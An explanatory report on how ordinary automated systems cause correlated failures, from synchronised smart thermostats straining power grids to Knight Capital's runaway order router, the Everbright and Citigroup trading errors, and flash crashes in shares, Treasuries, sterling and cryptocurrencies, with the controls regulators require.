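Ordinary thermostat settings can synchronise heating across homes even when nothing is faulty. Lee and Zhang (2022), in *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating*, studied data from thermostats in New York State. Many households lower the temperature overnight and let the thermostat raise it again before they get up, often on the default schedule. This may save energy in each home, but the heating comes on at the same time in the early morning and creates a peak in demand.

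For example, a hypothetical town might have 100,000 heat pumps that each draw 5 kW. On a cold night, each pump runs 40% of the time to hold the temperature steady. Since they run at different times, about 40,000 are on at any moment and use 200 MW. If every thermostat raises its target by three degrees at 6 a.m., all 100,000 run continuously until the houses are warm, and demand rises to 500 MW. The town may have used less electricity on average overnight, but its network needs two and a half times the capacity for that hour.

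Most New York homes still burn gas or oil, so synchronised thermostats do not yet have this effect on the electricity supply there. Lee and Zhang are concerned about what happens as heat pumps replace boilers. Manufacturers could update installed thermostats to spread out the default times or raise the temperature gradually. But a faulty update is also a risk to the grid, because it can change every thermostat at once.

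### Could household devices cause a blackout?

So far, the evidence that smart homes could cause a wide blackout comes from simulations, and their results differ. Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, modelled sudden, coordinated changes in household demand and concluded that these could lead to large power failures. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, simulated the same kind of changes on a model of a large North American grid that represented protective equipment in more detail. The simulated grid sometimes split into separate parts or had to disconnect some customers, but it could withstand many such disturbances without a complete blackout.

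The two studies disagree mainly about what happens after the first shock. A sudden rise in demand can overload a power line, which then switches off and shifts its load onto other lines. A model that includes only this chain of failures tends to predict a collapse. Real grids also have relays that automatically disconnect some customers when the frequency falls too far, which brings demand back into line with supply. A model without these relays overestimates the chance of a blackout, although relays can also respond badly to situations their designers did not expect. Both studies assume that someone coordinates the devices on purpose. An accidental fault could also make many units of a popular product act at the same time, but it would be less likely to do so at the worst time and place for the grid.

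Britain's protections were tested by accident on 9 August 2019. After a lightning strike, two large power stations and many small generators disconnected within a short time. The grid lost about 1.9 GW of supply, which has much the same effect on the balance between supply and demand as 1.9 GW of extra demand. The frequency fell to 48.8 cycles per second, and relays cut off about a million customers. The rest of the grid kept running, and the network companies restored those customers' supply within about 45 minutes. Rail disruption lasted much longer because the software on some trains shut them down when the frequency dropped, and some of those trains could not restart until a technician arrived.

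## How did one trading firm lose $460 million in 45 minutes?

On 1 August 2012, order software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Knight had no automatic cut-off between the software and the stock exchanges, unlike Britain's grid, where relays cut off customers in 2019 because a person would have reacted too slowly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

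### Old code on one server

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received a customer's order, called the parent, and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was about to start a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight needed new code to take part. The failure developed over nine years:

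1. **2003:** Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. **2005:** Programmers moved the counter that tracked how many shares of a parent order had traded. Power Peg depended on this counter to stop sending orders, but nobody tested whether it still worked.
3. **July 2012:** The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time.
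4. **From 27 July:** Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and no written procedure required a second person to check.
5. **1 August:** Orders carrying the flag arrived. Seven servers processed them correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg.

Installing the code gradually gave Knight little protection because the programme did not start until 1 August. Google's cautious release of its quota check in 2025 had the same problem, since the faulty lines did not run during the release.

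### A router that cannot tell when to stop

Suppose a customer wants 300 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time. A working counter subtracts each purchase from the total. With the counter disconnected, the router still has 300 shares to buy after every purchase:

| Child orders filled | Shares bought | Left to buy, working counter | Left to buy, no counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
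| 2 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 300 | 0, router stops | 300 |
| 4 | 400 | – | 300 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | – | 300 |

Knight traded an average of almost 1.9 million shares for each of its 212 parent orders. The SEC's order counts 4 million executions, or completed trades, while its press release, SEC (2013), counts more than 4 million orders sent. These measures differ because one order can trade in several parts or not at all, but both imply about 1,500 a second.

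This was a silent error at the router because each child order was valid and SMARS did not compare outgoing orders with incoming ones. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this information to SMARS.

### Missed warnings and a harmful repair

Knight had a chance to find the mistake before trading began. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30, some early orders for the new programme caused an internal system to send staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

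After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account also held positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring program sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so staff had to memorize them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong.

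Technicians then restored the previous version on the seven servers where the new code was working. That version contained Power Peg, and orders with the flag were still arriving, so all eight servers could now make the same error. Rolling back is often a sensible response to a fault that appears just after a release, but here it turned a fault on one machine into a common-cause failure.

Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have been safer, but Knight had no procedure for when to do this. It had also missed an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by using leftover test data to generate live quotes. Knight corrected that system without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

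### What would change with a learned model?

AI played no part in Knight's failure. SMARS was ordinary code, and Power Peg did what its altered instructions told it to do.

Even if a learned model had chosen the price and destination of each child order, a technician could still have missed a server, ordinary code would probably still have counted the shares, and staff could still have ignored the emails. Removing the new version would also have been just as dangerous if the flag triggered the wrong behavior in the old one.

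The error might have been harder to diagnose, because engineers could not have found a mistake in the model by reading its code. But a limit on the total value of orders would work for both kinds of software, since it depends only on the orders the system sends, and engineers would not need to find the cause first.

### The market access rule

US law already required such limits. The SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. It covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. They must have controls that are reasonably designed to:

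- block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for a customer or the whole firm;
- block erroneous orders, judged by price, size or duplication, including over a short period.

A firm must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, but the SEC found this statement inadequate. Knight had concluded from a review that it met the rule, but the review mostly checked that existing controls worked and did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

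Knight had a price limit in SMARS that stopped the system from trading more than 9.5% away from the best market price at the time the parent order arrived. The limit did not cover these 212 orders, because they were received before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. The account that filled with unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders.

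A rough calculation shows how much a connected limit could have saved. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without having them. The two sides together came to $6.65 billion, and the loss was about 7% of that. If the position had grown evenly, it would have increased by $148 million a minute:

| Limit on total position | Time to reach it | Loss at the same 7% |
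|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $0.1 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 6.8 minutes | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The position probably grew more slowly at first, when only one server was faulty, and smaller positions would have moved prices less. A firm-wide limit of $2 million would have been far too low for a company of Knight's size, but even a $1 billion limit would have prevented most of the loss. A check that compared shares ordered with shares traded could have triggered sooner, after the first few excess trades.

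The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

### European rules on testing and kill switches

The US rule leaves firms considerable freedom in designing their controls and does not mention a kill switch. The European Union's technical standard on algorithmic trading, in force since January 2018, is more specific. Firms must test their algorithms away from the live market, stress-test their systems every year at twice the heaviest message traffic of the previous six months, and be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once.

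The standard also requires a control that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a staff member turns it back on. At Knight, Power Peg repeated the same action thousands of times for each customer order, so such a control should have stopped it.

A kill switch protects less reliably because someone has to decide to use it, and it cannot reverse completed trades. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so pressing a switch after five minutes would still have left a loss of roughly $50 million.

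The United Kingdom kept similar rules after leaving the EU. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, requires firms to set appropriate trading limits and to fully test and properly monitor their systems. Citigroup's London business broke these rules in 2022, which shows that detailed requirements do not guarantee working controls.

### Everbright's two seconds

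China had a similar failure a year after Knight's. Everbright Securities, a state-controlled broker, was trading on small differences between the price of an index fund and the prices of the shares in it. On 16 August 2013, a trader asked a programmer how to use the system's function for re-sending orders, which Everbright had never tested. 欧阳良宜 explains in *光大乌龙指* that the programmer demonstrated it by pressing the button, which should have bought 24 stocks. But the program called the wrong function and tried to buy 24 whole baskets of the index's shares.

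The program generated 26,082 unintended orders within two seconds, according to the company statement in 张强's teaching case *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*. The orders were worth 23.4 billion yuan (about $3.8 billion), and 7.27 billion yuan of them traded. The rest did not, largely because each order could trade only at the five best prices on offer, and the exchange then cancelled whatever was left.

Everbright had set the trader a limit of 80 million yuan for the day, but the part of the system that sent orders did not properly check the available funds for this type of order, and the orders came to almost 300 times the limit. In a statement quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*, the China Securities Regulatory Commission blamed both the wrong program call and the failure of the limit. Neither defect alone would have done so much damage. Chen Jia reported in *Error costs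 Everbright millions* (2013) that the firm had used the system for fewer than 15 trading days and had never included the trading desk in its risk controls.

The exchange could not have stopped the orders either. In *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*, the Shanghai Stock Exchange says each order complied with its rules on price and size. The exchange checks in advance whether sellers own the shares they offer, but relies on brokers to check whether buyers can pay. Everbright was trading for itself, so the broker and the buyer were the same firm.

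Shanghai's main index rose 5.96% in about two minutes, and rumours of good news drew in other buyers. By the time Everbright explained the cause at 14:19, the index was almost back to the previous day's close. Investors who had bought near the top, thinking the rise was genuine, were left with losses.

Everbright protected itself better by selling fund shares and index futures before it announced the error. Selling index futures makes money if the index falls. 欧阳良宜 estimates that at that day's closing prices the firm might have made more than 50 million yuan. The regulator treated these sales as insider trading. It fined Everbright 523 million yuan and banned four managers from the markets for life, as Cai (2013) reported in *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright*.

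### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units, not the field for their value. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the order came to $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in British markets, follows the order through Citigroup's systems:

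| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Order entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by limits the trader could not override | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading algorithm's system | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The trader checked the order's value, but the price feed for that field was not working, so the software substituted a price of −1. The screen displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. An error message or a blank field would have been safer, because the substitute hid the fact that the price was missing. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

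A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The trader overrode the rest with one click. A second pop-up showed the remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

Citigroup's London desk lacked the most important check, a hard block on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had one, first installed in 2013 and set at $4 billion. London's main hard block applied to each stock separately and allowed up to $2 billion, so the basket of 349 stocks could in theory have reached almost $700 billion without triggering it. Everbright's orders had passed Shanghai's checks in much the same way, because each was acceptable on its own.

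Citigroup had weakened another check. Its algorithm suspended trading in a stock if the price moved by more than a set percentage after an order arrived. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% to 15% during the turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and its replacements did not act on 284 alerts. A second team's software filtered out most of the warnings, and the team's email arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

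The algorithm limited the damage because it was designed to spread sales over the whole day. It had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion by the time the trader noticed the wrong position and, after several attempts, cancelled the order. An index of European shares excluding Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes. The FCA says only that the order coincided with falls in several markets. Citigroup lost $48 million and paid the two regulators a total of £61.6 million in fines.

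The PRA adds that Citigroup had tested each system separately but had not tested how an order moved through all of them. The PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018.

| | Knight | Everbright | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mistake | Old code left on a server | Wrong function called | Number typed in the wrong field |
| Duration of faulty orders | 45 minutes | 2 seconds | 14 minutes |
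| Check that existed | Price limit and a $2 million position limit | Daily limit of 80 million yuan | Hard blocks and warnings |
| Why it failed | Did not cover these orders, or could not stop them | Not enforced by the software | Warnings overridden, no hard block on the total |
| Price movement | More than 10% in 37 stocks | Index up 5.96% | Index down just over 4% |

Only Citigroup's case involved a person overriding a warning. Citigroup has since set a $4 billion basket limit for London and cut the limit for each stock to $250 million.

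### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Similar weaknesses still appear in enforcement cases. The exchange Nasdaq Texas fined the broker TD Securities (USA) $85,000, partly because it had no adequate system for reviewing traders' overrides of soft blocks until July 2025, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, which appears to describe the same case, adds that the broker's price check allowed moves of 5% in some shares, above the exchange's 3% threshold for a clearly erroneous trade. The broker's predecessor firm also failed to apply the check to orders that clients amended electronically. Such cases can expose weak controls before they cause a large loss, but a fine of this size is unlikely to worry a large broker.

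Exchanges make operational mistakes too. On 24 January 2023, NYSE mistakenly ran its main and backup trading systems at the same time. It skipped the opening auctions, which collect early orders and set a starting price, for 2,824 securities. Tuoi Tre News' *NYSE fined $9 million by SEC over glitch that disrupted stock market* (2026) describes wild swings in the prices of well-known shares. In March 2026, NYSE agreed to pay $9 million over the failure.

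NYSE staff thought the systems were working and took about 40 minutes to realise that the auctions had not run, according to GRC Report's *SEC Fines NYSE $9 Million After Systems Failure Disrupts Thousands of Trades*. The SEC found that NYSE had no written procedure for checking whether the auctions had run. Like Knight, the exchange assumed that a routine step had succeeded.

### Why Knight bore most of the loss

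Knight's trades were binding even though they were mistakes, and the exchanges cancelled them in only six stocks. Knight's buying had pushed some prices up and its selling had pushed others down, so it lost money when it had to close the positions. Much of that loss was a gain for the firms on the other side of the trades.

Some outsiders lost money. The SEC notes that other investors received better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. In 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. An investor who bought one of these stocks near its peak had no simple way to get the money back.

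Knight's failure could have spread to other firms if it had been unable to pay for the shares it had bought. A clearing house stood between buyers and sellers, so the firms that had sold to Knight did not depend directly on its solvency. US trades took three days to settle at the time, and Knight used those days to sell the positions and find new money. Within a week, investors put in $400 million in return for most of the company, which left its existing shareholders with much of the cost. The following July, Knight merged with Getco, another trading firm.

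Knight's positions were also fairly well balanced. A 10% fall in the whole market would have cost it $350 million on the shares it owned but made it $315 million on the shares it owed, a net loss of $35 million. By contrast, Everbright's orders were all purchases and Citigroup's were all sales, so each pushed whole indices in one direction. That carries a greater risk of setting off other firms' programs and starting a market-wide price spiral.

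Finally, SMARS belonged to Knight alone. Other firms' programs reacted to its orders but did not contain Power Peg, so they could not repeat the error. If many brokers had used the same router from one supplier, a faulty update could have caused losses at all of them on the same morning, and a rescue would have been much harder to arrange.

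## How do trading programs turn a price fall into a flash crash?

A flash crash is a steep price fall that largely reverses within minutes. Unlike Knight's losses, which came from a fault in one firm's software, a flash crash can happen even when every program in the market works as intended. On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell 5% to 6% in about four and a half minutes and recovered within about 15 minutes, although no news explained either move.

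### The feedback loop

Buyers in an electronic market post the prices they will pay and the quantities they want. A seller in a hurry trades with the highest bidder first, then the next highest, and so on down. How far a sale pushes the price therefore depends on how many buy orders are waiting, which traders call depth. A crash can develop as follows:

1. A large sale uses up the best buy orders, and the price falls.
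2. Market makers' programs have bought more than they want to hold, so they sell some of it. Other programs sell because the price has dropped below a preset level.
3. Prices are now moving quickly, so programs post smaller buy orders at lower prices, or stop posting them.
4. The next sale meets less depth and moves the price further, which triggers step 2 again.

In this invented example, an investor sells 5,000 contracts in each of four rounds:

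| Round | Buy orders at each price step | Sold by the investor | Sold by other programs | Fall in price steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 500 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 15 |
| 3 | 200 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 |

The investor sells the same amount each time, but the price falls 20 times as far during the last sale as during the first. The price recovers when slower investors notice the bargain and buy, or when the programs start posting buy orders again.

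Withdrawing is sensible for each firm. In the main US share-index future, one price step is worth $12.50 per contract. A market maker that usually earns one step per contract loses $625 on a contract bought just before the fall in round 3, as much as it makes on 50 ordinary contracts. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, cites a theory that explains why such withdrawals can cause a crash without bad news. Under this theory, market makers keep too little capacity for a sudden rush of sellers because being ready to trade at all times costs money.

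### What happened on 6 May 2010

The official account is the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, produced with the SEC. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Prices had been falling all day and liquidity was already thin. In Eastern time, the crash developed as follows:

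- **2:32 p.m.:** A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owns against a fall.
- **2:32 to 2:45:** The program sells about 35,000 contracts. Fast traders buy some of them. Other firms buy the futures and sell shares or funds in New York, which spreads the selling to the stock market.
- **About 2:41:** The steepest part of the fall begins.
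- **2:45:28:** Fewer than 1,050 buy orders remain, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day. The exchange's software automatically pauses trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33:** Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon begins to rise.
- **3:08:** The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop.

Many individual shares were still falling while the future recovered. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, points out that the New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares, so orders for them moved to venues with fewer buyers. CME Group has an interest in highlighting problems outside its own market, but the joint report also describes these falls. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent, and Apple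 shares briefly traded at almost $100,000. Such trades were made against "stub quotes", prices far from market value that dealers posted only to meet a formal duty to quote.

### How a 9% rule speeds up

The fund company's program followed its instructions. It aimed to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time, so it sold more only when the market was busier. This rule was less cautious than it looks, because a busy market does not necessarily contain many people who want to keep what they buy. Fast traders who don't want to hold a contract sell it to one another, and each resale adds to the volume.

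Suppose all other trading comes to 20,000 contracts a minute. The table shows how many contracts the program sells if each one changes hands once, 6 times or 12 times within the minute, including the program's own sale:

| Minute | Once | 6 times | 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,962 | 2,772 | 3,744 |
| 3 | 1,977 | 3,297 | 5,844 |
| 4 | 1,978 | 3,580 | 8,111 |
| 5 | 1,978 | 3,733 | 10,560 |

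In the first column, sales settle just below 2,000 a minute, and in the second they approach about 3,900. In the third they keep growing, because each contract the program sells adds 12 to the volume, and the program then sells 9% of that, which is more than one contract. Sales keep growing whenever each contract sold leads to more than about 11 trades.

The real program probably did not run away like this, since it sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute up to 2:45. But resales clearly inflated the volume. The joint report found that in 14 seconds just before the pause, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The program's sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the same fund company had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount using methods that took account of price and time.

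### Was the sell order large enough?

The sell order accounts for where the crash began and roughly when, but it was small for such a big fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimated how far an order should move the price from its size and the market's usual volume and volatility. They calibrated the formula on about 400,000 orders in US shares, then applied it to five crashes:

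| Crash | Who sold | Actual fall | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1929 | Investors who had borrowed to buy shares | 25% | 46% |
| October 1987 | Portfolio insurers | 32% | 17% |
| Three days later | The investor George Soros | 22% | 6% |
| January 2008 | Société Générale, closing a rogue trader's positions | 9.4% | 10.8% |
| May 2010 | The fund company | 5.1% | 0.6% |

In the 1987 crash, portfolio insurers followed rules for selling as prices fell, so the feedback loop does not depend on modern trading speeds. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula predicts only about an eighth of the 2010 fall. They suggest that very rapid selling may have caused the rest, since the formula does not account for speed or for how fragile the market already was. Prices recovered while the program was still selling. About 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts were still unsold when trading paused, so the return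 of buyers must have mattered more than the end of the selling.

### The part played by high-frequency traders

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. They picked out accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while holding little, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These accounts made up 34% of trading volume on the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself.

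The high-frequency traders were far too small to absorb the sale. Their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and those of the slower market makers never exceeded 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term investors wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors wanted to buy.

As prices fell, the high-frequency traders first bought, then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, when the price was dropping fast. The statistical link between their trading and price changes was the same as on the previous days. This is evidence against their programs having malfunctioned or suddenly changed strategy, but they may still have made the crash worse, because a strategy that does little harm when there are many orders to trade against may add to a fall when there are few.

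The study also covers only completed trades, so it cannot show how many buy orders these firms cancelled. This is a serious gap because the central fact of the crash is that buy orders disappeared. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) examined the waiting orders, but its data did not identify who had placed them. The paper also includes a simulation in which flash crashes became more likely as fast traders who take liquidity increased relative to slower investors. The simulation shows that this mechanism could contribute to a flash crash, but not that it did so in 2010.

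### Broken links between markets

In *The Flash Crash* (2019), Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen focus on arbitrage between markets. If the E-mini future becomes cheaper than SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the same index, arbitrage programs buy the E-mini and sell SPY. This keeps the two prices close together and lets a seller in Chicago reach buyers in New York. When arbitrage stops, the seller can reach only the buyers in Chicago.

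Just before the crash, the same securities began to trade at different prices on different venues, and the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that when the gap was widest, sellers were asking over 1% less for the E-mini than buyers were offering for SPY. The fund company sold most of its contracts after the two prices had stopped moving together, which cost it an estimated extra $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or about 2.4% to 5.6% of the order's total value.

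The broken link helps explain why a fairly small order had such a large effect, but Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence only "suggestive", and it does not explain why arbitrage stopped when it should have been so profitable. Late data may be part of the reason. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of SPY trades reached the market with growing delays as the crash began. A firm that suspects its prices are out of date has good reason to stop trading. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to mark the reports as late, and prices started to recover immediately.

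However, rapid trading may itself have caused the delays. The recovery also followed the five-second pause, so the two effects are hard to separate. Heavy message traffic alone probably did not cause the crash, because the exchange handled a then-record daily total on 9 August 2011 without a similar collapse.

### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded on his own from London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel. His program posted four to six very large sell orders a few steps above the best selling price and moved them whenever the market moved, so they rarely traded. Other traders would see what looked like heavy supply and might sell, letting Sarao buy more cheaply.

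Sarao's program ran for more than four hours on 6 May. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), its orders were worth between $170 million and more than $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders. Sarao admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders, which the regulators had already linked to the loss of liquidity.

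The timing fits less well, because Sarao cancelled the orders at 2:40 p.m., about a minute before the steepest fall. That removed apparent selling pressure when he is supposed to have been adding to it. His program also usually had very little effect on the price. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) records that he switched it on 3,653 times over several years, and that the price fell by slightly more than one step on average while it ran. A 5% fall in the E-mini is about 200 steps.

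Aldrich and colleagues tested whether sell orders as far from the current price as Sarao's predict later falls, and found little or no relationship. They think Sarao is highly unlikely to have caused the crash and that the large sale in an already unsettled market is enough to explain it. But they cannot rule out that some firms' programs reacted to his orders by withdrawing, because those programs are secret.

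Sarao's guilty plea in November 2016 does not settle whether his spoofing caused the crash, since spoofing is a crime whether or not a crash follows. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped the government identify other market cheats. He had already spent four months in a London jail.

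### Treasuries in 2014 and sterling in 2016

The loop can also push prices up. On 15 October 2014, the prices of US government bonds (Treasuries) jumped and fell back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. Bond yields move in the opposite direction to prices. In those 12 minutes the 10-year yield moved within a range of 0.16 percentage points, according to Finadium's *what really happened to Treasury Bond liquidity on October 15, 2014?* Its range for the whole day was 0.37 points, but it closed only 0.06 points below where it opened. Since 1998 only three days had seen larger swings, all after major policy announcements.

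In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), five US agencies found no single cause for the episode. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, and market depth had fallen since then. According to the New York Fed's overview of the findings, high-speed trading firms sharply increased their buying during the 12 minutes and then sold, while bank dealers at times withdrew their offers to sell. When sellers withdraw, buyers have to pay more, just as sellers get less when buyers withdraw.

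The FIA, whose principal traders group represents the high-speed firms, replied that its members had continued to supply liquidity and kept spreads narrow (FIA, 2015). Both accounts can be true. If a firm cuts its offer from 1,000 bonds to 50 at the same price, the spread stays the same, but a large order will use up the offer almost at once.

On 7 October 2016, the pound fell nearly 10% against the dollar in about 40 seconds and regained most of the loss within ten minutes, according to *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018). It was the middle of the night in London and early morning in Asia, when few people trade pounds. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, puts the fall at about 9% in its *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017).

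The BIS again found several causes rather than one. Two of them were automatic forms of selling:

- **Stop-loss orders:** these are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level.
- **Options hedging:** a bank that has sold customers the right to sell pounds at a fixed price loses more as the pound falls. To protect itself, it sells more pounds on the way down.

Salmon, the Bank of England's head of markets, noted in the speech *Market Functioning* (2017) that human traders had withdrawn as well as programs. The BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) concludes that flash events now occur in more kinds of market than before. Most have ended quickly without immediate consequences for financial stability, but repeated ones could undermine confidence.

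Liquidity can also shrink over several days. During the turmoil over US tariffs in April 2025, the value of waiting orders near the market price in the E-mini fell by about 90%, according to Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil*. In late March, it had been between $250 million and $350 million at busy times. The fund company's $4.1 billion order of 2010 was more than ten times as large. CME Group, which owns the exchange, argues that the decline looks milder when the prices at which orders traded are also considered. This is a fair point about ordinary orders, but it is less relevant to a very large one.

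### Forced selling of cryptocurrencies in October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges build the selling step of the loop into their rules. Many let customers bet with borrowed money, and their software automatically closes a bet before the loss exceeds the customer's deposit. Someone who deposits $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole deposit if the price falls 10%, while someone who uses the same deposit to hold $20,000 loses it after a 5% fall. A 5% fall therefore forces the most indebted customers to sell, and their sales can lower the price enough to force the next group to sell.

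On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell by more than 10% within hours, and many smaller cryptocurrencies fell much further. The data firm CoinGlass counted about $19 billion of bets that were forcibly closed in 24 hours, the largest total on record, affecting about 1.6 million traders. The total includes borrowed money, so customers lost less than that.

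A broken link between markets again made matters worse. USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued customers' deposits at the price on its own exchange, so the fall there triggered more forced sales. Binance later paid affected customers about $283 million. The software that closed the bets was ordinary code and generally did what its designers intended, though using only Binance's own price was a poor design choice. Unlike the crash of 2010, this one began with real news, and prices recovered only part of the loss.

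### What fast traders add on ordinary days

Flash crashes take up a few minutes in years of trading, so they are a poor basis for judging fast traders as a whole. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld studied automated quotes, which the New York Stock Exchange introduced in 2003. Different shares got them at different times, so the researchers could compare shares with and without them. Automated trading narrowed spreads, especially in large companies' shares, which made trading cheaper for other investors.

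Fast traders also help prices reflect new information. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, on the three days before the 2010 crash, when high-frequency traders were net buyers, the price rose in the next second and stayed higher for at least 20 seconds. Fast traders make part of their profit at the expense of slower market makers whose quotes are outdated. Other investors may bear some of these losses, because a market maker who expects them will charge a wider spread.

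In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency traders usually supplied liquidity when a single share moved sharply, by trading against the price movement. When several shares moved sharply at once, they took more liquidity than they supplied. This makes sense, since a firm can accept a larger risk in one share if the rest of its holdings are safe. Liquidity on a normal day is therefore a poor guide to liquidity in a crash.

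### Do learned models make traders act alike?

The feedback loop can form among dissimilar programs, but it is stronger if all the programs sell on the same signal. If many firms relied on the same few learned models, or trained their own on the same data, they could reach the same wrong conclusion at the same moment, which would be a common-cause failure across companies.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators and central banks from large economies, warned in November 2024 that common models and data could make firms' trading more alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the same concern in April 2025. It added that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make stress more likely. Both bodies described possible risks, and neither identified a flash crash caused by a learned model.

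Real markets offer only indirect evidence. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. US share prices dropped and recovered within minutes, too quickly for most people to have read the report and traded on it, so programs that scanned the news probably did much of the selling. Those programs were much simpler than current language models. A language model might have doubted the report, but a mistake that the models shared would affect every firm using them.

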